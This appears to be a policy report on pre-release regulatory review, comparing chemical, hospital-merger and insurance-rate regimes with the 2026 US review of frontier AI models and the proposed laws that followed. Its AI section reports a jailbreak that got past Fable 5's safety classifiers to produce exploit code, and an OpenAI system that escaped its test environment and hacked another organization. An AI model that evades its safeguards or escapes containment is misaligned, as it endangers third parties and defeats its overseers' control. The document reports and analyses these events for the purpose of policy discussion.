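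EPA had some power to intervene, as GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) explains. It could restrict a chemical until it had more data, but only after finding that it knew too little to judge the chemical. It also had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies would make it in large quantities with substantial exposure. EPA could then propose an order limiting or prohibiting production. If the company filed proper objections, the order did not take effect, and EPA had to ask a federal court for an injunction, much as the antitrust agencies do with mergers.

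EPA often learned little about safety from the notices. Most contained no test data, and only about 15% included health or safety tests. The law did not require companies to test a chemical before filing, and some tests took over a year or cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company also had to submit any test results it had, so early testing could produce evidence against its own product.

EPA filled the gap with models that compared each new chemical with similar, already tested ones. In a 2001 industry study of one group of chemicals, the models predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very accurately but got effects on algae growth wrong about 25% of the time. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, complained that EPA treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of no harm.

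The sales and uses in a notice were only estimates. After the 90 days, a company could make far more of the chemical or sell it for other purposes without telling EPA, unless the agency had issued a rule requiring a new notice.

Companies filed 40,151 of these notices between 1979 and June 2016, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. EPA and the companies agreed on 1,729 orders restricting a chemical (about 4% of the total), and companies withdrew another 2,082 notices (about 5%) when EPA was preparing to act. An EPA official told GAO that companies often gave up on a chemical when the agency asked for test data and they were not sure of earning back the cost. EPA could not directly order a company to run those tests under the new-chemicals section, but it could restrict production until it had the results. Like the SEC's comment letters, EPA's requests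 were enough to end some projects.

EPA did much less about the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when the reviews began. By 2005, it had used its main power over existing chemicals to regulate only five substances or groups of substances, while it had taken some action on over 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals. The legal standard for restricting an existing chemical was harder to meet, so the notice period does not explain the whole difference. But the notice period gave EPA a chance to negotiate before a company had built a factory and found customers.

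### When silence stopped meaning yes

In June 2016, Congress began requiring EPA to make a formal finding on the risk of each new chemical before the company can start production. EPA still has a 90-day deadline, but if it misses the deadline, the chemical now stays off the market.

The table compares the last three full years under the old law with six years under the new one. It leaves out the transition, when EPA restarted the reviews that were still pending. The data come from EPA's pre-reform figures and its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

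| | Fiscal years 2013–15 | Fiscal years 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Premanufacture notices per year | 628 | 179 |
| Applications for the low-volume exemption per year | About 411 | 247 |
| Chemicals entering production per year | 355 | 133 |
| Restricted by an order | 5% of notices filed | 37% of reviews completed |
| Withdrawn | 9% of notices filed, when EPA was preparing to act | 18% of reviews completed, for any reason |
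| Not allowed onto the market, at least until further testing | No separate count | 1% of reviews completed |

EPA now has a veto but used it to keep a chemical off the market in only 17 of the 1,413 reviews it completed in those six years, and a court later threw out nine of the 17 orders. Restrictions, however, became about seven times as common. A company that cannot start without EPA's finding has a strong reason to accept conditions.

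Under the same law, EPA let 66% of chemicals through without restrictions in fiscal year 2019 but only 14% in 2023. Companies filed about 200 notices of all kinds in each of those years, so the stricter treatment does not seem to have deterred many of them. But the companies most worried about restrictions may already have stopped filing by 2019.

### Why filings fell

The drop in filings may have causes other than the veto. Premanufacture notices fell from 589 in fiscal year 2015 to 371 in 2018, and then to 178 in 2019. EPA raised its fee for the largest companies from $2,500 to $16,000 on the first day of fiscal year 2019 (Belton 2019, *Is TSCA Impeding Innovation in New Chemicals?*). The new fee was small next to the cost of a toxicity test, but it may have discouraged companies from filing for chemicals they might never make. A rush to file before the increase cannot explain the drop,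 because filings stayed near the lower level for years. Belton also suggests that some companies were waiting for the new rules to become clearer, while others expected restrictions.

Delay is another possible cause. EPA estimates that having to make a finding on every notice increased its workload about fivefold. In June 2022, its new-chemicals division had only two human health risk assessors. From 2017 to 2022, EPA typically completed fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). Officials said the agency had not missed its deadlines, because companies had "voluntarily" paused the 90-day count in almost all cases. A company had little to gain by refusing to pause it, since EPA can restrict a chemical because it lacks information.

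The delays have continued. According to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) by the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, 416 of 453 pending chemicals were past the 90-day deadline in May 2026, and 307 had waited more than a year. EPA has tried to speed up by grouping similar chemicals, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* reports that the agency once finished 106 risk evaluations in two months. Committees in both houses of Congress drafted changes to the law in 2026, but Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, expected Congress to do no more than renew EPA's power to charge fees before the end of the year.

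The restarted reviews allow a closer comparison, because companies that filed in the same year ended up under different laws. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, which advises chemical companies, followed these cases in Bloomberg Law's *New Chemicals Under New TSCA* (2018). Among notices filed in fiscal year 2016, about half of the chemicals that EPA had finished reviewing under the old law were in production by May 2018, compared with only 22% of those whose reviews restarted under the new law.

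That 28-point gap probably overstates the effect of the new law. Chemicals that raised difficult questions took longer to review, so they were more likely to be pending when the law changed. The chemicals whose reviews restarted also had less time to reach the market by May 2018.

Later figures suggest that the gap did not last. From fiscal year 2021 to 2024, companies filed 858 notices of all kinds and started producing 440 new chemicals, about one for every two notices, which was also the usual rate before 2016. The ratio is rough because many of those chemicals came from earlier notices, but it suggests that the lasting fall in new chemicals came mainly from companies filing fewer notices rather than from a smaller share of notified chemicals reaching production.

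### Different chemicals or different filings?

EPA's orders changed how companies could make and sell some chemicals. An order might require gloves, or further testing once production reached a certain volume. Orders also commonly barred a manufacturer's customers from reselling the chemical until EPA had issued a related rule, and issuing that rule could take more than a year. Bergeson & Campbell argues that many customers would rather keep buying an older, unrestricted chemical than take on the record-keeping that comes with a slightly better new one.

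Manufacturers have said much the same. In GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 16 of 19 companies interviewed reported delays, and six said the process gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. GAO did not choose the companies to represent the industry. But if the companies are right, some of the safety gained from stricter review is lost when customers keep using older, more harmful chemicals. Belton notes that EPA took the position that it could no longer credit a new chemical for being safer than the one it would replace.

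A company can also get a quicker review by making no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year. Some companies may have kept production low for this reason, as merging firms keep deal prices below the filing threshold. But applications for this exemption fell too, by about 40%, so companies did not replace most of the missing notices with exemption applications.

There is little evidence on whether chemists designed safer molecules because they expected a stricter review. EPA could test this by running the same toxicity models on chemicals submitted for review before and after 2016. Outsiders could not easily do this, because about 95% of notices contained information that companies claimed was confidential, according to EPA officials in 2005.

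### A hospital merger and a public report

In Massachusetts, hospitals and other health-care providers must notify the state's Health Policy Commission of a planned merger or similar deal. The parties must then wait for a 30-day preliminary review, according to the commission. If it opens a full review of the effect on costs and competition, the parties must wait until at least 30 days after its final report. Most notices go no further than the preliminary review. The commission cannot block a deal, but it can refer its findings to the state's attorney general, who can sue.

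The best-known case began when Partners HealthCare, the state's largest hospital system, tried to buy South Shore Hospital, south of Boston. In February 2014, the commission reported that the deal would increase medical spending by $23 million to $26 million a year and referred the case to the attorney general, Martha Coakley. Coakley negotiated a settlement that would have allowed the purchase but limited Partners' price increases for several years.

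The settlement needed a judge's approval. The commission and many others criticized it, and the judge rejected it in January 2015. By then Maura Healey had succeeded Coakley and had said she was prepared to sue to stop the purchase. Partners abandoned the purchase in February.

Partners kept pursuing the purchase for about a year after the commission's report and stopped only when it had lost its settlement and faced a lawsuit. But the report gave opponents a detailed public estimate of the deal's cost, which they could use in court.

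In 2018, the commission warned that a merger creating Beth Israel Lahey Health, another large hospital system, could also raise spending. The merger went ahead in 2019 after Healey obtained a seven-year limit on price increases. In both cases, the commission supplied the analysis, and officials with more power decided what to do.

Massachusetts also has a reviewer that can refuse, the health department. Hospitals need its permission for many large building projects, and the commission comments on their applications (Massachusetts Health Policy Commission, 2025). In 2022, the commission found that a planned expansion by Mass General Brigham, formerly Partners, would increase spending. Within months, Mass General Brigham withdrew its plan for new outpatient centers, after health department staff made clear they would not recommend approval. It gave up faster than Partners had in 2014, when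 the next step after the report was a negotiation with the attorney general. But these are only two cases, and a company can drop a building plan more easily than a merger it has already agreed to.

Since March 2022, the Oregon Health Authority has been able to approve, approve with conditions or veto large health-care mergers. Two of the most prominent deals fell through before the authority decided. CareOregon, a nonprofit health insurer, and the California insurer SCAN called off their planned combination in February 2024. Oregon Health & Science University dropped its plan to take over Legacy Health, a Portland hospital system, in May 2025.

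Opponents had criticized both Oregon deals, but finances and politics also changed during the long reviews, so the veto may not have been decisive. Massachusetts and Oregon also have different hospital markets, and companies in Oregon can choose not to propose deals they expect the authority to refuse. Both states have had so few large deals that comparing how many failed would show very little about the veto.

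Massachusetts has extended its review without giving the commission a veto. Its rules now cover deals involving significant private investors, and Robinson+Cole's *Massachusetts HPC Expands Reporting Requirements and Oversight Authority* says that changes in effect since May 2026 also give the commission more freedom to open full reviews. Researchers could test the effect of those changes by comparing newly covered deals with similar ones in a neighboring state that does not require notice.

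### States that can reject an insurance premium

Health insurance allows a comparison among many more reviewers. Some US states require an insurer to get the regulator's approval before charging new premiums. Others only require the insurer to file them, under "file and use" rules, and some states had no power to review premiums at all.

Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2015) compared these groups in *States With Stronger Health Insurance Rate Review Authority Experienced Lower Premiums*, using 2010 to 2013 premiums for people who bought their own insurance, adjusted for other differences among the states. The strongest regulators could reject a proposed premium and also required insurers to spend a minimum share of premiums on medical care. In those states, the average annual premium fell from $3,526 to $3,452. In states with file-and-use rules or no review, it rose from $3,422 to $3,683.

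The gap between the two groups therefore shifted by $335, or about 10% of a typical premium. Some of that shift may come from the rule that insurers spend a minimum share of premiums on medical care, because the comparison combines that rule with the power to reject. The states also chose their own laws, and a state that gives its regulator a veto may have more determined officials or voters who care more about insurance costs. Either could hold premiums down in other ways. Lower premiums are not always good for customers, since an insurer may offer a narrower choice of doctors or leave the state.

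A federal rule brought some of the weaker states close to review without a veto. From September 2011, insurers had to submit proposed increases of 10% or more for review. If officials found an increase unreasonable, the insurer could still charge it but had to publish a justification. Premiums in the weaker states rose anyway, but this provides little evidence about whether publicity works. The average rise was under 8% over three years, so many increases were probably too small to need a review.

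### How much a veto adds

The chemical figures give the most direct estimate. Restrictions rose from about 5% of notices to 37% of completed reviews, so the reform may have added conditions to roughly 30 of every 100 chemicals. The veto alone probably added fewer, because Congress also made EPA examine every chemical it had once been free to drop and told it to ignore costs when judging risk. Either change could have increased restrictions even if companies had kept the right to proceed after 90 days. As with CFIUS, a count of refusals would miss most of the veto's effect, because EPA restricted hundreds of chemicals and barred very few.

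The insurance study points in the same direction, with a difference of up to about 10% in premiums, but it cannot separate the effect of the veto from the effects of other rules and politics in the states that had one. The hospital cases are too few for any estimate, but they suggest that a reviewer without a veto can have a large influence when somebody with more power uses its findings.

These comparisons measure the difference between a strong power and a weaker one, and none shows the effect of review without any power. Before 2016, EPA could propose an order and go to court, and the Massachusetts commission could turn to the attorney general. In many file-and-use states, the regulator could still object to a premium after the insurer had started charging it. The difference between a veto and no power at all could well be larger than these estimates.

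## US pre-release review of AI models in 2026

The AI review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 gives officials up to 30 days with a new model but no power to block its release. Unlike chemical companies, developers do not have to submit anything, which makes the review weaker on paper than any of the older ones. Yet within four weeks of the order, the government had forced one developer to withdraw a new model and persuaded another to postpone a launch.

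### Testing before the order

The government was already testing unreleased models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, including some of unreleased models.

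Pressure for more formal review had grown in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release to the public and gave it only to cyber defenders and software infrastructure providers, through Project Glasswing. No law or order required the company to restrict access.

### What the order provides

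On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model." If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," and work with officials to choose those partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

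The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public would wait longer than 30 days if a developer first gave its partners a few weeks alone with the model. The order sets no minimum wait and does not say what happens when the period ends. The developer may release the model at any time, because the order expressly does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

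The threshold is classified. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, based on tests of their ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. An AI developer would therefore find it harder to stay just below the threshold than a merging firm or a chipmaker would, though it might learn roughly where the threshold is by asking about several models.

The order gives developers little reason to take part, since it offers no safe harbor like the one that leads foreign investors to file with CFIUS. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could have gaps if major developers decline, and that those who accept may face probing questions about their models' design and training. In the earlier inequality, the order adds costs of waiting and disclosure but no loss from a challenge, so the inequality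 predicts that a developer with something to hide will decline. The argument over 14, 30 or 90 days suggests that some of those involved doubted declining would be so easy.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, a week after the order. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a less capable model. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and was released only to Glasswing partners.

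Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers to look for ways around the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the month before launch, it also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. A developer that expects an official review might well prepare this way. But Anthropic had withheld its earlier Mythos model before the order existed, so it might have taken the same steps without any review.

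At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the letter. The letter seems to have worked like the "is informed" letters sent to Nvidia, since the later withdrawal notice said a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls for this kind of purpose.

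The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak," a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit code.

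Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, officials other than the government's own testers must have had the final say over the ban.

The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also interrupts more of ordinary users' harmless coding requests. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively, DW reports. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards,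 along with staff and computing power to help with the tests.

The government examined Fable 5 before its release, but this did not protect Anthropic, because the government withdrew the model three days after release over something it had learned since. The changes that can clearly be traced to the government, the new classifier and the promises, came after the ban rather than during the earlier testing.

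### A request before launch

While the ban on Fable 5 was still in force, OpenAI told officials about its plans to release its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, and about their capabilities. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked OpenAI to release them first to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

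OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave around 20 companies access, with the government having approved their participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's own *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default," because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them.

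On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government involvement before launch | Officials helped test the safeguards | OpenAI previewed its plans and the models' capabilities |
| How officials intervened | An export-control letter, three days after launch | A request, before launch |
| Who could use the model in the meantime | Nobody | About 20 companies at first |
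| Time until officials accepted broad access | 18 days from the letter | 12 days from the start of the preview |
| What the developer reported changing | A safety classifier, and its commitments to the government | Who received access first |

OpenAI might have agreed to a request with no legal force because refusing risked a ban like Anthropic's, which lasted 18 days. As a rough calculation, if every day without a broad launch costs a developer the same amount, accepting a certain 12-day delay to avoid a possible 18-day ban makes sense only if the chance of a ban is above two in three. A much smaller risk would have been enough for OpenAI, because nobody knew on June 26 that Anthropic's ban would last only 18 days, withdrawing a product that customers already use is worse than launching it late, and OpenAI could still serve some customers during the preview.

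OpenAI's stated reason was that a short preview was the best route to broad availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. That is consistent with fear of a ban, but also with a wish to influence the new framework. The company was also still testing its safeguards, so the preview may have delayed broad release by less than the full 12 days.

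### A licence in practice?

Critics said the administration's approach amounted to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argues that the order had actually created an involuntary preapproval system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* draws the same conclusion from the sequence of events. It describes the ban on Anthropic's models as an implicit threat to every later release and argues that OpenAI must have noticed.

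A narrower reading is that the government used an existing export power against particular models, over a particular security concern, and then withdrew the controls. Just Security points out that the order creates no licensing system and could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority. It expects that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose one. On this reading, OpenAI simply agreed to a request, and a later developer could refuse a similar one.

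The narrower reading is right about the order's legal effect, but it does not explain what OpenAI did. The order did not require OpenAI to wait for approval, yet OpenAI postponed its planned open launch and released the models broadly only after the government agreed. In practice, the White House therefore had something close to a veto in June and July, which came from the export controls rather than the review.

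It is less clear whether this amounts to a lasting system. The SEC gained its effective veto through thousands of filings over many years, while the evidence here is a single launch postponement, which came two weeks after an alarming ban. Anthropic may also have been a special case. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Center for American Progress cites that dispute as a reason to distrust the government's motives, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

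Both episodes also took place before the voluntary framework was ready, so they are good evidence of what the government could do to a developer outside it, but not direct evidence of what a 30-day review does.

AI developers found the risk of a challenge hard to estimate because they had only one unpublished letter and one informal request to go on. Merger lawyers can advise clients using decades of cases and published guidelines. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system." This uncertainty could lead a cautious developer to consult officials more often than it would under a clear rule. It could also delay harmless models whose developers cannot tell that officials won't intervene.

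### The August framework

The White House said in early August that it had completed the framework on time, but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework itself. A White House official said officials would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified.

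Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* describes parts of the framework, based on people familiar with White House briefings. The framework covers only closed models, which people can use through the developer's service but cannot download. A covered model must also have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. These conditions could be broader than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities.

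During the review, the framework would limit which employees could use the model. The government would keep the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. These precautions would reduce the risk a developer takes by sharing its model, which could be worth billions of dollars to a thief. The Congressional Research Service had warned that collecting sensitive details in federal systems would make those systems a target. But if very few people can use the model, officials may not be able to test it thoroughly in 30 days.

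Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. This lets testers examine the product with its safeguards, which may be more important than the underlying model for preventing misuse. But by then the developer has finished most of the work and has customers waiting. EPA could bargain with chemical companies before they had built a factory, but reviewers of a nearly finished model will probably find it easier to change the safeguards, the first users or the launch date than the model itself. The two developers reported changes of these kinds in June.

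The exclusion of open models is harder to justify on safety grounds. The government could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 because Anthropic controlled access to it. Once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can reliably take it back, so time before release matters more. A developer could avoid review by publishing its model openly, much as merging firms arrange deals to fall outside the filing rules. A company that makes its money by selling access is unlikely to give its model away just to avoid a voluntary 30-day review, but the exemption could matter more to a company already undecided about whether to publish openly.

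### Rules that few developers have read

In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. Officials had shown the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The coalition argued that this secrecy strengthens the biggest companies while everyone else works without knowing the rules.

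The harm to smaller developers depends on whether the framework covers them. Axios expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, which would then have no waiting period to plan for. Companies that are catching up face a greater problem because they may not know whether their next model would be covered, while the largest developers have already discussed the rules with the officials who will apply them.

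Companies that use AI can also lose out, because trusted partners get the strongest models before anyone else. A bank or security firm chosen as a partner gains an advantage over one that is not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the order sets no criteria for choosing these partners. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

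Attempts to obtain the documents have had little success. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration later declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether developers taking part may still share models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments.)

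### Who does the testing, and for whom

The White House sidelined CAISI for part of the year, although its testers and existing agreements with the main developers made it the obvious agency to run the reviews. CNN's Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that CAISI deleted its May announcement within days, at the White House's request, because it might conflict with the coming order. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings with other agencies. Some officials wanted the NSA to take over the testing, while others thought only CAISI had the right staff.

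Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a later Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government implemented the order. CAISI can therefore no longer influence developers through public reports, the way the Massachusetts commission influences hospitals. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI has continued to test models, but that its findings seem to have had little effect because neither companies nor other agencies are legally required to act on them.

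The agency is also small. Gold puts its staff at roughly 30, about a third as many as its British counterpart has. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one, according to a November Associated Press report (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). It had no permanent director. The government had hired and fired one within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By then the government had renamed the agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

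The Associated Press also reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress test results to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring the center more attention and money.

According to an earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Those are the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

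Such a move could make the testing more influential, because the testers would work for the people who make the decisions. It would also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a decision was based on the tests. In the Fable 5 case, the public learned what CAISI thought of the safeguards only because Anthropic chose to disclose it. A merger agency may also have political motives, but it has to present its evidence to a judge to stop a deal.

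### Releases since August

In early August the White House would not say when companies would begin using the framework. Late that month, people at AI companies were still confused about which kinds of model it covered, according to Gold. Reporting on the framework has mostly been about its secrecy and the struggle over who should run it, so it is unclear which models developers submitted between August and December, how long they waited, what they changed, and whether any developer declined.

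Because the government has not published the rules and has stopped CAISI from publishing results, the best evidence is likely to be in developers' launch announcements and system cards (technical reports on a model's tests and risks). A developer that agreed to a review has some reason to say so, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in June, but one that declined has much less, so a count based on these documents would probably overstate participation.

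Government testing of a model would not by itself show that the framework had an effect, because CAISI could have tested the model under agreements that existed before the order. A review can also delay a release by less than the review's full length. If a developer finishes a model on September 1 and needs 25 days for its own safety tests, a 30-day government review that starts the same day adds only five days. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know when the developer would otherwise have launched the model and how the version it submitted differed from the one it released.

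Developers did change some practices in this period for other reasons. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had escaped its test environment and hacked into another organization's system. Anthropic and Meta then reported similar incidents. The companies began strengthening their testing procedures, and OpenAI planned to pause model training for several weeks while it made internal changes. In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

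The OpenAI incident happened during the company's own testing. If companies follow the reported advice to share nearly finished models, a 30-day review would often begin too late to prevent a similar accident.

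## How far the evidence carries over to AI

Congress has not decided whether AI developers must submit new models for review, or whether the reviewer may stop a release. The proposals range from a compulsory wait, with no power for the reviewer to refuse, to full licensing. Reviews of mergers, share offerings and chemicals give some idea of what each proposal would do, although AI models differ from all three in several important ways.

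### What companies and lawmakers have proposed

On June 2, the day of Trump's order, OpenAI published a plan that comes closer to pure notice-and-wait review than any of the older US regimes. Under *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI would have to test the most capable models before their public release, once it had the staff and equipment. It could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

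Eight days later, Anthropic published a framework with several options for blocking or restricting models (Anthropic, 2026). Under it, a government agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, or if the outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked the time or access to do the job. It could also act if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court and forbid it to act on its own view of the risk.

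In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, which was narrower than some of those options. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would ask a judge to block the release, much as the antitrust agencies do with mergers (Neely, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, 2026). After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

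In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that vetting should be compulsory and that a model that fails should not be released to the public. Either CAISI or government-licensed private auditors could do the vetting. Sexton adds that any decision to block a model should have a time limit and be as reversible as possible.

Three bills in Congress, none of which has become law, would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

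| Proposal | Before release | If officials do nothing | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI tests the model, up to a legal deadline | The developer may release it after the deadline | Nobody, under the review itself |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer tests the model and publishes the results; no fixed wait | The developer may release it | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen |
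| Third Way's memo | CAISI or a licensed auditor judges whether the model is safe | The memo does not say | The government or a licensed auditor |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer publishes a report, at the latest on release; no fixed wait | The developer may release it | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval | The model stays off the market | The government, by withholding approval |
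| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company test the model | The sponsors' announcement does not say | The Commerce Secretary |

Only OpenAI's blueprint combines a required wait with a reviewer who cannot refuse. The MONITOR Act is a licensing law, and Hashim and colleagues give no time limit for its approvals. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. The new version still lets the government block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards.

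The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill's power to halt models as a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers. That power would start almost at once, but most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect. In September, Senate negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

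### Reports without a wait

California, New York and Illinois already require disclosure but no waiting period. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their laws as centering on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's public account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days and publish a report on each new model, which they can do on the day of the model's release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and allows 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar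 on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

The EU also relies on reports. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time they release the model in the EU. Unlike the American reports, which go mainly to the public, this one goes to officials. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model.

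These duties resemble the accounting rule, which imposed no wait but still seems to have steered some listed companies away from buying competitors. But antitrust officials could sue over what companies disclosed under that rule, while the state laws mainly punish developers for failing to disclose risks or follow their own frameworks. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than a day's revenue for even the smallest developer the law covers.

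Disclosure may still be useful to lawmakers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence about AI risks before lawmakers decide on stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims.

### The argument for a window without a veto

Supporters of OpenAI's approach do not have to show that developers will obey a reviewer who cannot stop them. Their argument needs four things to be true:

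1. The review tells the government something it would not otherwise know.
2. The reviewer can finish in time.
3. Somebody can act on what the reviewer finds.
4. Developers expect all this and make their models safer beforehand.

### Would officials learn anything new?

A merger notice may be how officials first learn of a deal. They would find out about a new public AI model without a notice, because companies announce their launches, but they may not know what the model can do. OpenAI points out that the government has resources no company can match, including classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear weapons. Government testers might recognize a danger that the developer's staff would miss.

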